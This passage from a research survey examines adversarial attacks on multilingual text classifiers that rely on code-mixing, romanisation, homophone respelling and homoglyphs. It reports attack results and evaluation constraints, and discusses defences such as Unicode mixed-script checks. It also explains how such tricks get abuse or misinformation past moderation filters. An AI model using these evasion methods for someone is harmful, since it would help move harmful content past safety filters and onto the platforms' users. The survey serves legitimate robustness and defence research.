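Kodali and colleagues tested these measures against people's ratings of 16,642 Hindi–English sentences. A program based on the two grammatical theories generated 10,726, and the other 5,916 came from Twitter. Most real posts are acceptable, so the researchers damaged some of them by swapping or deleting words or by translating a stretch of text into another language and back. Three students rated each sentence from 1 to 5. All the raters were native Hindi speakers who had studied both languages at school. The researchers told them to ignore how the Hindi was spelled in Latin letters.

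All three raters gave the same score to only 16% of the generated sentences and 23% of the tweets. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of sentences with the most disagreement from the analysis, so the remaining ratings overstate how much bilinguals agree.

The counts were only weakly correlated with the ratings. The strongest correlation was −0.2, between ratings and the number of switch points in the generated sentences. For tweets, every correlation was close to zero. A linear combination of the code-mixing index, switch points, sentence length and other measures explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings. In that analysis, sentences with more switches tended to get lower ratings, but the code-mixing index had no significant effect.

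The researchers then trained models to predict the average rating. In a 2025 revision they added newer ones, of which Llama 3.2 3B did best. These are the average errors, in points on the five-point scale:

| Prediction | Generated sentences | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Small network using only the counts | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without examples, Hindi in Latin letters | 0.95 | 1.02 |
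| Trained Llama 3.2 3B, Hindi in Latin letters | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Trained Llama 3.2 3B, Hindi in its own script | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Difference between two human raters | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Kodali and colleagues conclude that the trained models outperform the human baseline. But the comparison favours the models, because they predict an average of three ratings, while the baseline compares two individual ratings, which vary more. The models may also have learned to detect damage unrelated to mixing, such as deleted words, which would make a sentence bad in any language.

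Neither grammatical theory clearly produced more natural sentences in *Comparing Grammatical Theories of Code-Mixing* (Pratapa and Choudhury, 2021). In that study, 59 crowd workers rated the naturalness of generated Spanish–English tweets after passing a test of both languages and of mixed text. When sentences were compared in pairs, the matrix-language sentence had the higher average rating 962 times and the equivalence sentence 930 times.

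Both theories did clearly better than mixing without grammar. One comparison used sentences made by replacing words at random from a dictionary, keeping only those that broke every version of both theories. Raters preferred sentences that obeyed the equivalence constraint to these by 215 to 81, and preferred matrix-language sentences by 151 to 58. So a filter based on either theory would improve an attack's output on average. But raters still chose the rule-breaking sentence more than a quarter of the time, so breaking a rule is weak evidence that a particular sentence is implausible. Raters also preferred sentences with fewer switches.

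### What could replace "one language only"?

A first condition could limit the text to two named languages that the intended writers share. Neither theory does this for an attack like Bumblebee, which applies a partial version of the equivalence constraint and still mixes many languages in one sentence. This condition needs a word-level language detector, with all the errors described earlier. It also has to be combined with some check on how the two languages fit together:

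| Check | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of switches | A language label for every word | Ignores word order and word choice |
| Equivalence constraint | A translation, a word aligner and a parser | Rejects many ordinary one-word insertions unless relaxed |
| Matrix-language rules | The same tools, plus a list of words that can't switch alone | Reject some function-word switches that bilinguals use |
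| Trained acceptability model | Thousands of rated sentences, preferably in the same language pair | An attack can search for its errors |
| Bilingual raters | Several people from the relevant community for each sentence | Slow, and the raters disagree |

The grammatical checks are easiest to apply while an attack is building a mixture, because it has the original sentence and can get a translation. Someone who receives only the finished mixture would first have to reconstruct a version in each language. The checks also need accurate translations and alignments. Bhat and colleagues first tried machine translation and automatic alignment, but the translations weren't literal enough and small alignment errors disrupted the programs, so a linguist translated and aligned the sentences by hand. Pratapa and Choudhury later used automatic tools throughout for Spanish and English, and their raters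 liked the mixtures less when the translation was poor. The checks can work with a parser for only one of the languages, since Bhat and colleagues copied the structure of each English sentence onto its Hindi translation.

A trained model is the only automatic check here that could learn that "neeras" is too formal, but it needs a lot of data. Kodali and colleagues' Hindi–English models beat random guessing on English–Telugu sentences without further training, but a constraint needs to do better than that. Even on Hindi–English tweets, the average error is about 0.7 points, so a sentence that people would rate 3.3 could easily pass a constraint that requires a rating of 4.

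The most defensible approach is probably to use a relaxed grammatical check or a trained model during the search, then have bilinguals rate a sample of the results. The raters should also rate real mixed-language posts, without knowing which texts came from the attack. Researchers could then require the attack's sentences to score about as well as the real posts. This avoids choosing an arbitrary pass mark and accounts for the imperfect scores that people give even to real mixed text.

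## Is the same language in another script still the same language?

A Hindi sentence written in Latin letters is still Hindi to someone who speaks the language, but it shares no letters with the same sentence in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Kodali and colleagues' raters could ignore how the Hindi was spelled in Latin letters, but models and language detectors can't, because they receive only the characters.

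A detector can confuse transliteration with code-mixing in one script or with homoglyph substitution. Code-mixing in one script changes part of the language but keeps the alphabet. Homoglyph substitution replaces characters with lookalikes that are encoded differently, so the language and the visible text stay the same. For example, Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, assigns different numbers to the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", though most fonts draw them identically.

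| Change | What a reader sees | What the tokeniser produces | What a detector probably reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transliteration: "खाना बहुत अच्छा था।" becomes "Khana bahut achha tha." | The same Hindi sentence in another script | Different tokens, mostly pieces of words | Another language that uses Latin letters, unless the detector has learned romanised Hindi |
| Code-mixing in one script: "The food was very good" becomes "The khana was very good" | An English sentence with one Hindi word | The same tokens, except for "khana" | English |
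| Homoglyphs: "The food was very good" becomes "The fооd was very good", with two Cyrillic letters | The same English sentence | Rare pieces or an "unknown" token in place of "food" | English with less confidence, or another language if there are many swaps |

Only the code-mixed sentence contains a new language, yet it is the one that a detector is most likely to accept.

A language-consistency constraint can wrongly reject transliterated text even when the detector identifies the language correctly. CLD3, for example, has one code for Hindi and another for Hindi in Latin letters, so a constraint that requires the original and the transliteration to have the same label would reject romanised Hindi.

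Some romanised words are also spelled the same as English ones. "The" is a common spelling of थे, the Hindi for "were", and "use" is a common spelling of उसे, which means "him" or "her". The model receives the same token in either language, so only the context can distinguish them.

### Hindi in Latin letters under attack

When Tan and Joty inserted foreign words into English sentences, they generally kept those words in their original script. They tested the alternative on English and Hindi by running Bumblebee, their phrase-swapping attack, with the Hindi in each script. For the Latin version, they converted all the candidate phrases with published transliteration dictionaries. These are the accuracies under attack, in percent:

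| Victim model | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in Latin letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 61.35 | 41.97 | 19.38 |
| XLM-R base | 48.62 | 30.01 | 18.61 |
| mBERT | 37.70 | 23.41 | 14.29 |
| Unicoder | 49.34 | 30.00 | 19.34 |

Romanisation made the attack much stronger against every model, including the XLM-R models, whose training data included similar text. One likely reason is that Devanagari marks words as Hindi, whereas "khana" in Latin letters could be a rare English word or a name. If the dictionaries listed several spellings for a word, the search would also have had more options. Without a random mixture in Latin letters for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the script and how much from the search.

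Tan and Joty usually kept the original script for fairness. Words often have no standard transliteration, so a model may fail because the researchers picked an odd spelling. Hindi speakers write बहुत ("very") as "bahut", "bohot" or "bhut", among other spellings, while a strict letter-by-letter conversion gives "bahuta". A model that fails only on "bahuta" may have no trouble with the spellings people use.

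The counterargument is that people do romanise, as Tan and Joty acknowledge. Writers who mix languages tend to put the borrowed words into the script of the rest of the sentence, and many people romanise whole messages. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai et al., 2025) sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian organisation that advises on pregnancy and newborn care. Romanised messages made up 82% of the Hindi sample, 73% of the Telugu and 64% of the Punjabi, but only 39% to 45% of the Kannada, Nepali and Marathi.

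A Hindi evaluation that allows only Devanagari would exclude the way most of these people write. The lack of a standard spelling is a good reason to take spellings from real writers rather than leave romanised text out.

### What newer models do with romanised text

Khullar and colleagues asked eight language models to sort the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. The five strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 1 to 8 points lower in F1 on romanised messages than on native-script ones. One model's gap reached 24 points for Nepali. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

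Different people wrote the romanised and native-script messages, so the two groups may also have differed in content. To control for this, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 mostly English health prompts into both scripts for each language. The average gap was 5.4 points, which they attribute to the script. But GPT-4o may be worse at writing romanised text than native-script text, which would also produce a gap.

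Converting the real romanised messages back to their native script recovered most or all of the loss:

| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Written in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanised | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanised, then converted to native script by GPT-4o | 80.1 | 78.0 |

The errors also leaned towards saying that a message had too little information. The four best models wrongly gave that label to 25.2% of romanised non-emergencies, compared with 12.8% of those in native script. In one example, GPT-4o labelled a romanised Hindi question about what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy as too vague, but correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script. So a change of script can change the label even when nobody has searched for an input that fools the model.

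Models sometimes understand a text and still label it wrongly. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge the written reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, on the translated prompts. For romanised Hindi, 92% of the wrong labels followed reasoning that showed adequate understanding, but for Telugu only 31% did. When both versions of a prompt passed this test, scores were still lower for the romanised versions (70.9) than for the native-script ones (74.8).

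A possible explanation comes from Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They searched Llama and Gemma models for units that respond mainly to one language, counting both single neurons and patterns of activity across neurons as units. For each language, they compared the units found for its native-script and romanised versions, and measured the share of all these units that were common to both. In a small Llama model, this overlap was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi activated a largely different set of units.

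Shuffling the words in a sentence usually changed the active units much less. For several languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. These units therefore seem to respond more to how a language looks than to its grammar. The separation persisted in larger models that handled romanised text better, so a low overlap doesn't mean a model can't process the text. Verma and colleagues used an automatic transliterator, whose spellings are more regular than the ones people use.

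Two papers suggest that models do worse on romanised text mostly because they have had too little training on it and its spelling is irregular, not because of the Latin alphabet itself. Developers can address both causes. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) reports that models trained from the start on romanised text scored only 0.5% to 1.3% lower on average than models trained on native scripts, depending on the romanisation tool. They did about as well in Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. Romanisation can also be useful. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes RomanSetu, a method that romanises text for models trained mainly on English and cuts the number of tokens per word by a factor of two to four.

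### Spellings that sound the same

An attack can exploit this irregular spelling directly. *AdvCodeMix*, the attack on posts that already mix Hindi or Bengali with English, often in Latin letters, searches in much the same way as TextFooler, starting with the most influential words. Instead of synonyms, it tries three changes to each word, in this order:

1. It respells part of the word with letters that sound similar, so the Bengali "bhalo" ("good") becomes "valo".
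2. It repeats a letter, so the Hindi "mafi" ("pardon") becomes "mafii".
3. It translates the word into the other language, so the Hindi "byaah" becomes "wedding".

The victim models classified sentiment, and these are the F1 scores of two of the five:

| Victim model and text | Before attack | Up to 2 words | Up to 4 words | Up to 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, Hindi–English | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
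| mBERT, Bengali–English | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Older network (Bi-LSTM-CNN), Hindi–English | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Older network (Bi-LSTM-CNN), Bengali–English | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The sentences average 12 words in the Hindi–English set and 15 in the Bengali–English set, so changing eight words alters more than half of a typical text. The scores also combine all three methods. Respelling "bhalo" as "valo" changes neither the language nor the script, while replacing "byaah" with "wedding" changes the language. The only figure the paper reports for each method is the share of the vocabulary that the method could alter (80% to 93%), so readers can't tell how much of the damage respelling alone caused.

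Volunteers rated the changed texts from 0 (most similar to the original) to 4, and nearly all the averages were below 1. These ratings look generous. One text received 0.2 even though the attack had turned "plz" into "pzzz" and "jabo" ("I will go") into "xbo". In another text, the attack replaced the insult "dumb" with "goonga", Hindi for "mute".

The simpler respellings are plausible, though. The writer of one Bengali original had already spelled "bhai" ("brother") as "vai", the same change from "bh" to "v" that the attack makes. *Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (2023) reused the respelling attack and found that models with extra training on mixed text and on how words sound were more robust than the alternatives.

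Chinese allows a different version of the attack, because many characters share a pronunciation. 在 ("at") and 再 ("again") are both "zài" in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters. Many people type Chinese by entering pinyin and choosing a character, so picking the wrong one is a common mistake. The attack in *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) replaces characters with random others that have the same pinyin. It uses pinyin only to find the replacements, so the output stays in Chinese characters, whereas writing "zai" in the text would be transliteration.

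Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of substitute: homophones, dictionary synonyms, words proposed by a language model, and characters that share visual parts. Homophones and dictionary synonyms fooled the victim models far more often than the other two. An attack that combined all four succeeded on 96.00% of examples in sentiment classification and 98.16% in a task like XNLI. When the whole sentence had to meet a strict requirement for similarity in meaning, it still succeeded on 87.50% of the sentiment examples.

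Four volunteers rated 30 examples from each attack. On sentiment, the homophone versions scored highest for both keeping the original label and fluency. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that readers can mentally correct a familiar typing error. A language detector would presumably still classify these texts as Chinese, so a language-consistency constraint would accept them, and rejecting them would require another constraint.

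### Lookalike letters

Readers have nothing to correct in a homoglyph attack, because the substituted characters look like the originals. In one example from *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), Google Translate correctly rendered "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal", but when a Latin "a" was replaced with the Cyrillic "а", it produced "папа", the Russian for "father".

If a model's vocabulary contains a token with the Cyrillic letter, the model receives the vector for that rare token; otherwise, it receives an "unknown" token. Either way, it loses access to some or all of what it learned about the original word. Boucher and colleagues tested homoglyphs alongside other invisible changes, such as control characters that reverse the stored order of the text. With up to five changes per sentence, homoglyphs and two of the other methods reduced the performance of IBM's toxic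 comment detector by up to 75%.

Replacing characters with lookalikes still works on some classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a test on a classifier for machine-written text that initially caught every sample. It missed 13% of the samples when 5% of the characters were replaced and 41% when 20% were replaced, but replacing more made no further difference. Chat models often handle the substitution better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular ones recognise many homoglyphs and restore the original character. Its attack therefore uses only lookalikes that the models fail to recognise, such as one version of the digit 7.

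As a general defence, Boucher and colleagues turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped most homoglyph attacks on a translation system and all attacks of the other kinds, but lowered translation quality on unchanged text by 6.2%. An alternative that takes less computation is to map each unusual lookalike to its common counterpart before the model receives the text.

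Unicode also has a standard test for suspicious mixtures of scripts, which Davis and Suignard (2025), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, set out. Let S(c) be the set of scripts that use character c. For a word w with characters c_1, ..., c_n, the test computes

R(w) = S(c_1) ∩ S(c_2) ∩ ... ∩ S(c_n)

If no script is in all the sets, R(w) is empty and the word is mixed-script. In "pаypal", the first "a" is Cyrillic and has the set {Cyrillic}, while the other letters have {Latin}, so the sets share no script. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script. Japanese normally combines several scripts, so the test needs an exception for it. Docs.rs' *unicode-security 0.1.2*, a code library that implements the test, handles this with extra combined sets for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

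A single-script test can give different results for a sentence and for its words. "The खाना was very good" fails as a whole sentence, but each of its words passes. Checking word by word therefore lets people mix scripts between words while still catching a Cyrillic letter inside an English word. It also causes some false alarms, because ordinary Chinese words such as "T恤" ("T-shirt") can contain a Latin letter.

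The test also misses some homoglyphs. The standard, which the Unicode Consortium maintains, distinguishes three kinds of lookalike text:

| Kind | Example | Does the mixed-script test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-script | "pаypal" with a Cyrillic "а" | Yes |
| Whole-script | "сосоа" entirely in Cyrillic letters | No |
| Single-script | "paypaI" with a capital "i" at the end | No |

A program can catch the last two by replacing all characters that look alike with one standard character and comparing the result with known words. None of these checks identifies a language. "Khana bahut achha tha" passes the mixed-script test, just as an English sentence would, because it is entirely in Latin letters.

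### Which script changes should the constraint permit?

A language-consistency constraint should treat language and script as separate conditions. Let lang(x) be the language of a text regardless of script, and let A be the set of scripts in which people write that language in the kind of text under test. Then:

C_script(x, x_adv) is true if and only if lang(x_adv) = lang(x) and every script in x_adv is in A.

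For Hindi messages like those Khullar and colleagues collected, A would contain Devanagari and Latin. For Serbian, which has two alphabets in everyday use, it would contain Cyrillic and Latin. English in Devanagari letters would fail unless real texts of the same kind contain it. Respellings and homophones would pass but would still have to meet the constraints on meaning and readability. Code-mixing in one script would fail unless the researchers allow the second language.

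Homoglyphs need separate handling, because the Cyrillic letters in "fооd" would break the rule on scripts even though the word is still English. Researchers should record any lookalike letters and map them to their usual equivalents before running the language check. The check then won't wrongly flag these words, and researchers can report results for homoglyphs separately from those for transliteration.

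Transliteration is easier to verify in an attack because the original text is available. Researchers can convert the changed text back to the original script and compare the two. If only the script has changed, they should match apart from small differences in spelling. This is safer than running a language detector on the converted text, because conversion can disguise a change of language. For example, the English sentence "The food was very good" becomes something like "द फूड वॉज़ वेरी गुड" in Devanagari, which a detector would probably call Hindi. The converter should change as little as possible, since a language model that corrects errors could hide what the attack did.

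When an attack changes the wording as well as the script, the converted text won't match the original. Researchers then need a detector trained on romanised text, which will be less accurate than detectors for native scripts. They also need native speakers to read a sample, who could say which language it is in and whether they would expect to see those spellings. *The Invisible Gap* (2026), which compares automatic scores with native speakers' judgements of romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, warns that text can score well and still be judged poor by readers.

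Given Tan and Joty's concern about fairness, researchers should also test the victim model before the attack on the original texts, romanised with spellings taken from real posts. Suppose its accuracy is 80% in Devanagari, 72% in ordinary romanised spelling and 40% under attack. The drop from 80% to 72% would show how much worse the model serves people who romanise, and the drop from 72% to 40% would show what the attacker gained by searching.

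## Does the answer depend on who reads the text and what the system is for?

Suppose an attack takes the review "The food was good but the service was slow" and translates the second half into Hindi. Roth and colleagues' rule treats the Hindi as a fault in the attack, but this kind of mixing is what Tan and Joty want to test. The two groups could get the same wrong label from the same model on this text and still disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

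Roth and colleagues assume that each text the classifier receives is in one language. They write that this assumption allows them to require consistency, and they call code-mixing a different scenario. Tan and Joty point out that people in societies such as Singapore and Papua New Guinea often mix languages in casual conversation, and argue that a system serving them has to handle this. The papers therefore disagree about what people will send to the model, not about how the model behaves. Sampling the messages a particular product receives can settle this question for that product, while experimenting on the model cannot.

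Neither assumption fully justifies how it is used. An English review translated entirely into German is still in one language, so the one-language assumption gives no reason to reject it. The victim models that Roth and colleagues attacked had also been trained on German. Rejecting the translation requires a further assumption, for example that the attacker's readers know only English. The one-language assumption also may not hold for all of their data. If the estimate that 3.5% of tweets switch languages applied to their roughly 1,600 test tweets, about 56 would be mixed, though whoever compiled the dataset may have filtered those out.

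Tan and Joty describe their attacks as "extreme code-mixing" and acknowledge that real mixed sentences usually combine only two languages. The way multilingual people write is therefore a much weaker reason to test a sentence that mixes fifteen languages than one that mixes two.

### What may the attacker submit?

Assumptions like these belong in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know about the system and what they may submit to it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticise research on defences for claiming to improve security without describing a realistic attacker. Most of their examples involve images, but Morris and colleagues built their four families of text constraints on this work.

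Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of inputs that an attacker might be free to use. The last column here applies them to language:

| The attacker may submit | Example | May the language change? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can tell from the original | They found no convincing real case | No |
| Any altered copy that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match | Yes, if the audience understands the result |
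| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets past security guards | Yes, if the language is normal in that place |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam that has to deliver an advertisement | Yes, if the recipients can read it |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone | Yes |

The attacker has to start from a given original only in the first two rows. A spammer can write in Hindi from the beginning, which leaves no original language for the text to be consistent with. A language-consistency constraint therefore makes most sense when the attacker has to pass on a particular text.

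The answer also depends on who receives the text. Viewers of a pirated boxing match put up with odd cropping because they want to see the fight, so they in effect collude with the attacker. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for text, in which readers of an illegally copied PDF know someone has altered it but don't care as long as the meaning survives. Non-suspicion constraints don't apply in these cases. Where they do apply, the standard varies, since a sentence that looks normal in a kindergartner's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. "The khana was very good" would be ordinary in many family group chats but strange in a contract.

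### Does an attacker need to be subtle?

Many researchers assume that an attack must be subtle. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes it as necessary that people can't easily notice the attack. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the traditional definition, which requires the change to be imperceptible, but then lists Tan and Joty's work among the available attacks. That work mixes languages, and a reader would easily notice a switch from English to Chinese in the middle of a sentence.

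Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should drop the imperceptibility requirement, because someone who posts abuse wants to get it past the filter and have readers understand it. In their example of a real attack, the writer splits a swear word with a space and adds "peace" three times at the end. They built an attack called ROCKET from tricks like these, along with letter swaps and stray characters. It uses only the victim model's decisions, as someone facing a real filter would have to.

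On one collection of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time and needed about 19 queries per text, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time and needed about 78. When human raters scored how well the attacks preserved the harmful meaning of toxic texts, ROCKET averaged 1.98 out of 2, and BERT-Attack, which takes replacement words from a language model, averaged 0.35. But crude methods like ROCKET's don't work everywhere. On two spam datasets, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1% and 6.5% of the time.

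None of ROCKET's rules changes the language, and its only victim model was English. But the reasoning also applies to switching languages, because a bilingual person can do it without any technical knowledge, and readers who know both languages will understand the result.

The opposing view is that carelessly written text fails with human readers. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, holds that practical attacks need to be unnoticeable and grammatical. A researcher's blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, compares a scam that begins "You have win the lottery" with a fluent version and argues that real attackers aim for the fluent one because it has to convince the recipient. Chen and colleagues partly concede that fluency matters, since spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, but their claim is about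 priorities when an attacker can't meet every goal.

Both sides describe real attackers, but those attackers have different purposes. A scammer has to persuade the reader, while someone posting abuse only has to be understood. Switching to Hindi would ruin a lottery scam aimed at people who read only English, but an insult aimed at a Hindi speaker would still be understood.

### Five settings

A changed text is a legitimate attack in a given setting if it can reach the model, serves the attacker's purpose with the people who read it, and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Applying these conditions gives the following verdicts, which are inferences from the arguments above and not findings from any of the papers:

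| Setting | Full translation | Mixture | Transliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer who reads one language | No | Only if the reviewer can follow it and finds it normal | Only if the reviewer reads the new script and finds it normal |
| Moderation for a bilingual audience | Yes | Yes, in languages the audience shares | Yes, if the audience can read it |
| A system that detects the language first | Only against the whole system | Yes | Only against the whole system |
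| A model sold for one language | No | Yes, if real text in that language contains such words | Yes, if people write the language that way |
| A task whose answer depends on the language | No | Only if the answer clearly stays the same | Yes, unless the task is about script |

In the first setting, a person who knows only English checks what the classifier lets through. A Hindi text may fool the classifier, but the reviewer will notice it and can hold it back or ask a colleague who reads Hindi. A non-suspicion constraint fits this setting because the attacker has to get past both the classifier and the reviewer. A single foreign word may get past the reviewer if the context makes its meaning clear, as with "khana" in a restaurant review. Romanised Hindi would get past a reviewer who knows only Hindi if they are used to reading it in that script, but English written in Devanagari would puzzle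 nearly any English speaker. If reviewers are so rushed that they approve whatever they can't read, a full translation also becomes valid, because it achieves what the attacker wants.

Tan and Joty's assumption best fits moderation for a bilingual audience. They point out that their attacks could get misinformation past a filter while keeping it readable for multilingual people. The readers may be colluding, as when members of a group share a banned claim, or they may include the target of the abuse. In both cases the attacker only needs readers to understand the message, so a translation works as well as a mixture. A mixture of fifteen languages fails because hardly anyone could read it. Tan and Joty also note that people may mix languages to escape censorship, and that making models better at reading mixtures could help the censor. A message that gets past a filter is still a successful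 evasion, whether or not the filter is desirable.

Some systems run a language detector before any classifier. If L(x) is again the detector's top choice, and F_en and F_hi are classifiers for English and Hindi, the whole system S works like this:

- S(x) = F_en(x) if L(x) is English
- S(x) = F_hi(x) if L(x) is Hindi
- S(x) = "reject" otherwise

Feeding a Hindi translation straight to F_en tests a case that would rarely occur, because the detector would normally send that text to F_hi. If F_hi then mislabels it, the attack has succeeded against the system, but the result isn't evidence about F_en. If the system has no Hindi classifier and rejects the text, the attack has failed, since nobody will read the message. A mostly English mixture usually does reach F_en, so it is a fair test of that classifier. Many detectors misidentify romanised Hindi, so it is hard to predict where the system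 will send it. Researchers should therefore attack S and record where each text went.

Rejecting all mixed-language text would stop many of these attacks. *Perturbations in the Wild* observes that robust systems often use software or human reviewers to remove altered texts, which is easiest when an attack follows fixed rules. But a rule against mixed-language text also removes what ordinary bilinguals write. Tan and Joty cite research showing that multilingual people with aphasia, a language disorder, mix languages more than others do because they have trouble finding words. Such a rule would exclude them especially often.

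When a model is sold for one language, the seller's claim determines which inputs are valid tests. If a company sells a classifier for English reviews, the classifier's failure on a Hindi review doesn't contradict the claim. Its failure on "The khana was very good" might, if the company sells it in India, where English reviews can be expected to contain Hindi words for food. Romanised text is likewise a fair test of a Hindi product, because many Hindi speakers write that way. A seller who wants to exclude it should specify "Hindi in Devanagari".

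When the correct answer depends on the language, the constraint serves the same purpose as a constraint on meaning, whatever one assumes about bilingual users. Morris and colleagues gave the example of telling Modern from Early Modern English. A more everyday example is a program that assigns each customer's message to an agent who speaks its language. If an attack translates an English message into French and the program then picks a French-speaking agent, the program is right and the attack has failed. A half-English message may have no single correct agent, so someone has to decide on the answer before scoring the attack. A Hindi message rewritten in Roman letters should still go to a Hindi speaker.

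### Fragile, or just unable to read the language?

The main objection to counting changes of language as valid perturbations is that they can test whether a model knows a language rather than whether it is robust to small changes. An English speaker who can't answer a question in Swahili hasn't been tricked, and neither has a model with no training in Swahili. Calling the model's error an adversarial example is misleading because the model could never process Swahili, whereas the term implies that a small change disrupted a model that could otherwise process the text.

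A deployed system still has to handle text it can't process properly. A missing ability is also easier to exploit than sensitivity to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues compare the effort of subtly altering a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it with that of simply knocking the sign over. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary input wrong. Someone facing a filter that can't process Hindi can do much the same by writing plain Hindi, without searching for a mixture of languages that gets past it.

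Both points are right, but they concern different claims. Chen and colleagues separate the use of adversarial examples to expose security problems from their use to measure how well a model copes with varied input, and ask researchers to say which they are doing. The reason a classifier failed is irrelevant to the claim that people can get banned content past a platform, but it matters a great deal to the claim that a model is fragile, because different failures need different remedies. Training on attacked examples may help a fragile model, whereas a model that can't process Hindi needs either Hindi training data or a surrounding system that sends Hindi texts elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues stress that defenders often have options outside the classifier, so a system may be able to handle a text that its model can't process.

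Researchers can often tell whether a model fails on mixed English and Hindi because its Hindi is poor or because the languages are mixed by giving it each sentence in English, in Hindi and in the mixed form. If it gets the English right and both of the others wrong, poor Hindi is a likely explanation. If it gets only the mixture wrong, it evidently knows enough of each language for that sentence. It may still lack a separate ability to read mixtures, though Tan and Joty's results count against this for XLM-R large. That model handled most random mixtures and failed only when the attack searched for the worst ones, whereas a model unable to read mixtures would have done badly on both.

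How much any of this should matter to a developer depends partly on how often such texts arrive. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The same arithmetic works for language. Suppose model A is right on 95% of English messages and 60% of mixed ones, while model B manages 93% and 80%. If q is the share of messages that are mixed, B makes fewer errors when

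0.20q > 0.02(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 9%. Gilmer and colleagues add that some errors cost more than others. If an error on a mixed message does five times as much harm, B becomes the better choice once about 2% of messages are mixed.

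## How do evaluations score an attack that changed the language?

Evaluators usually report one success rate for hundreds or thousands of attacked texts, so they need a rule for outputs that flip the label but are no longer in the original language. They can reject these outputs, count them as successes and report the number of language changes separately, or ask people to judge them.

### Rejecting the text

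Roth and colleagues reject it. They first compute the label-flip rate, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the victim model's prediction changes, whatever the quality of the changed text. Their main measure is the validated success rate (VSR). An output counts towards it only if it meets four conditions:

- The victim model gives it a different label from the original.
- Its BERTScore, a measure of similarity to the original, is at least 0.6.
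- The Lingua detector's confidence in the original language is at least 0.5.
- Its BARTScore, a measure of fluency, is at least −9 under a strict standard or −11 under a loose one.

The rate is then

VSR = (outputs that meet all four conditions) / (inputs attacked)

BERTScore pairs each token in one text with the token in the other that has the most similar vector, then averages the similarities. BARTScore measures how probable the text is under a multilingual language model. Its values are negative, and values closer to zero mean the text is more probable.

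An invented example shows how much the language condition can matter. Suppose an attack changes 1,000 English inputs, with these results:

| Outputs that | Number | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| flip the label | 600 | 60% |
| also pass on similarity and fluency | 520 | 52% |
| also pass on language | 430 | 43% |

The language check rejects 90 of the 520 outputs that passed every other check, which lowers the success rate from 52% to 43%. Suppose a second attack gets 480 outputs past the other checks, and only 10 of them fail the language check. The first attack has the higher success rate without the language check, at 52% to 48%, but the lower one with it, at 43% to 47%.

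The 9-point difference can understate how often the first attack changed the language, because some outputs in another language also fail other checks. Suppose 50 of the 80 outputs that failed on similarity or fluency were also in another language. Then 140 of the 600 label flips, or 23%, involved a change of language, including the 50 that the other checks rejected. Such overlap is likely in practice, because a sentence that switches languages halfway may also get a low fluency score.

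The word "validated" promises more than the checks deliver. Roth and colleagues describe the aim modestly, as finding outputs that don't obviously violate the principles of adversarial examples. All nine of their published samples pass, even under the strict fluency standard. Here are the three for the positive review "I love that it keeps the wine cold", all of which the victim model labelled negative:

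| Attack | Output | Similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| mCLARE | I not love that it keeps the wine cold. | 0.96 | −7.11 |
| mBAE | I doubt that it keeps the wine cold. | 0.92 | −7.60 |
| Trained generator | In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold! | 0.82 | −7.63 |

The first two are no longer positive reviews, so the victim model correctly changed its label. They also score higher on similarity than the third, the only one still favourable. This fits Morris's finding that BERTScore was almost useless as a constraint. The fluency score has similar problems. The best of the nine, −4.89, went to a French output containing "vraiment bon mieux" (roughly "really good better"), which Roth and colleagues cite as ungrammatical.

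Other automatic checks have the same weakness. Chiang (2023) found that the constraints on meaning and grammar in synonym-substitution attacks were "highly insufficient" for detecting invalid outputs. A language check can't make up for this, since all three wine reviews are in English.

### Thresholds set by hand

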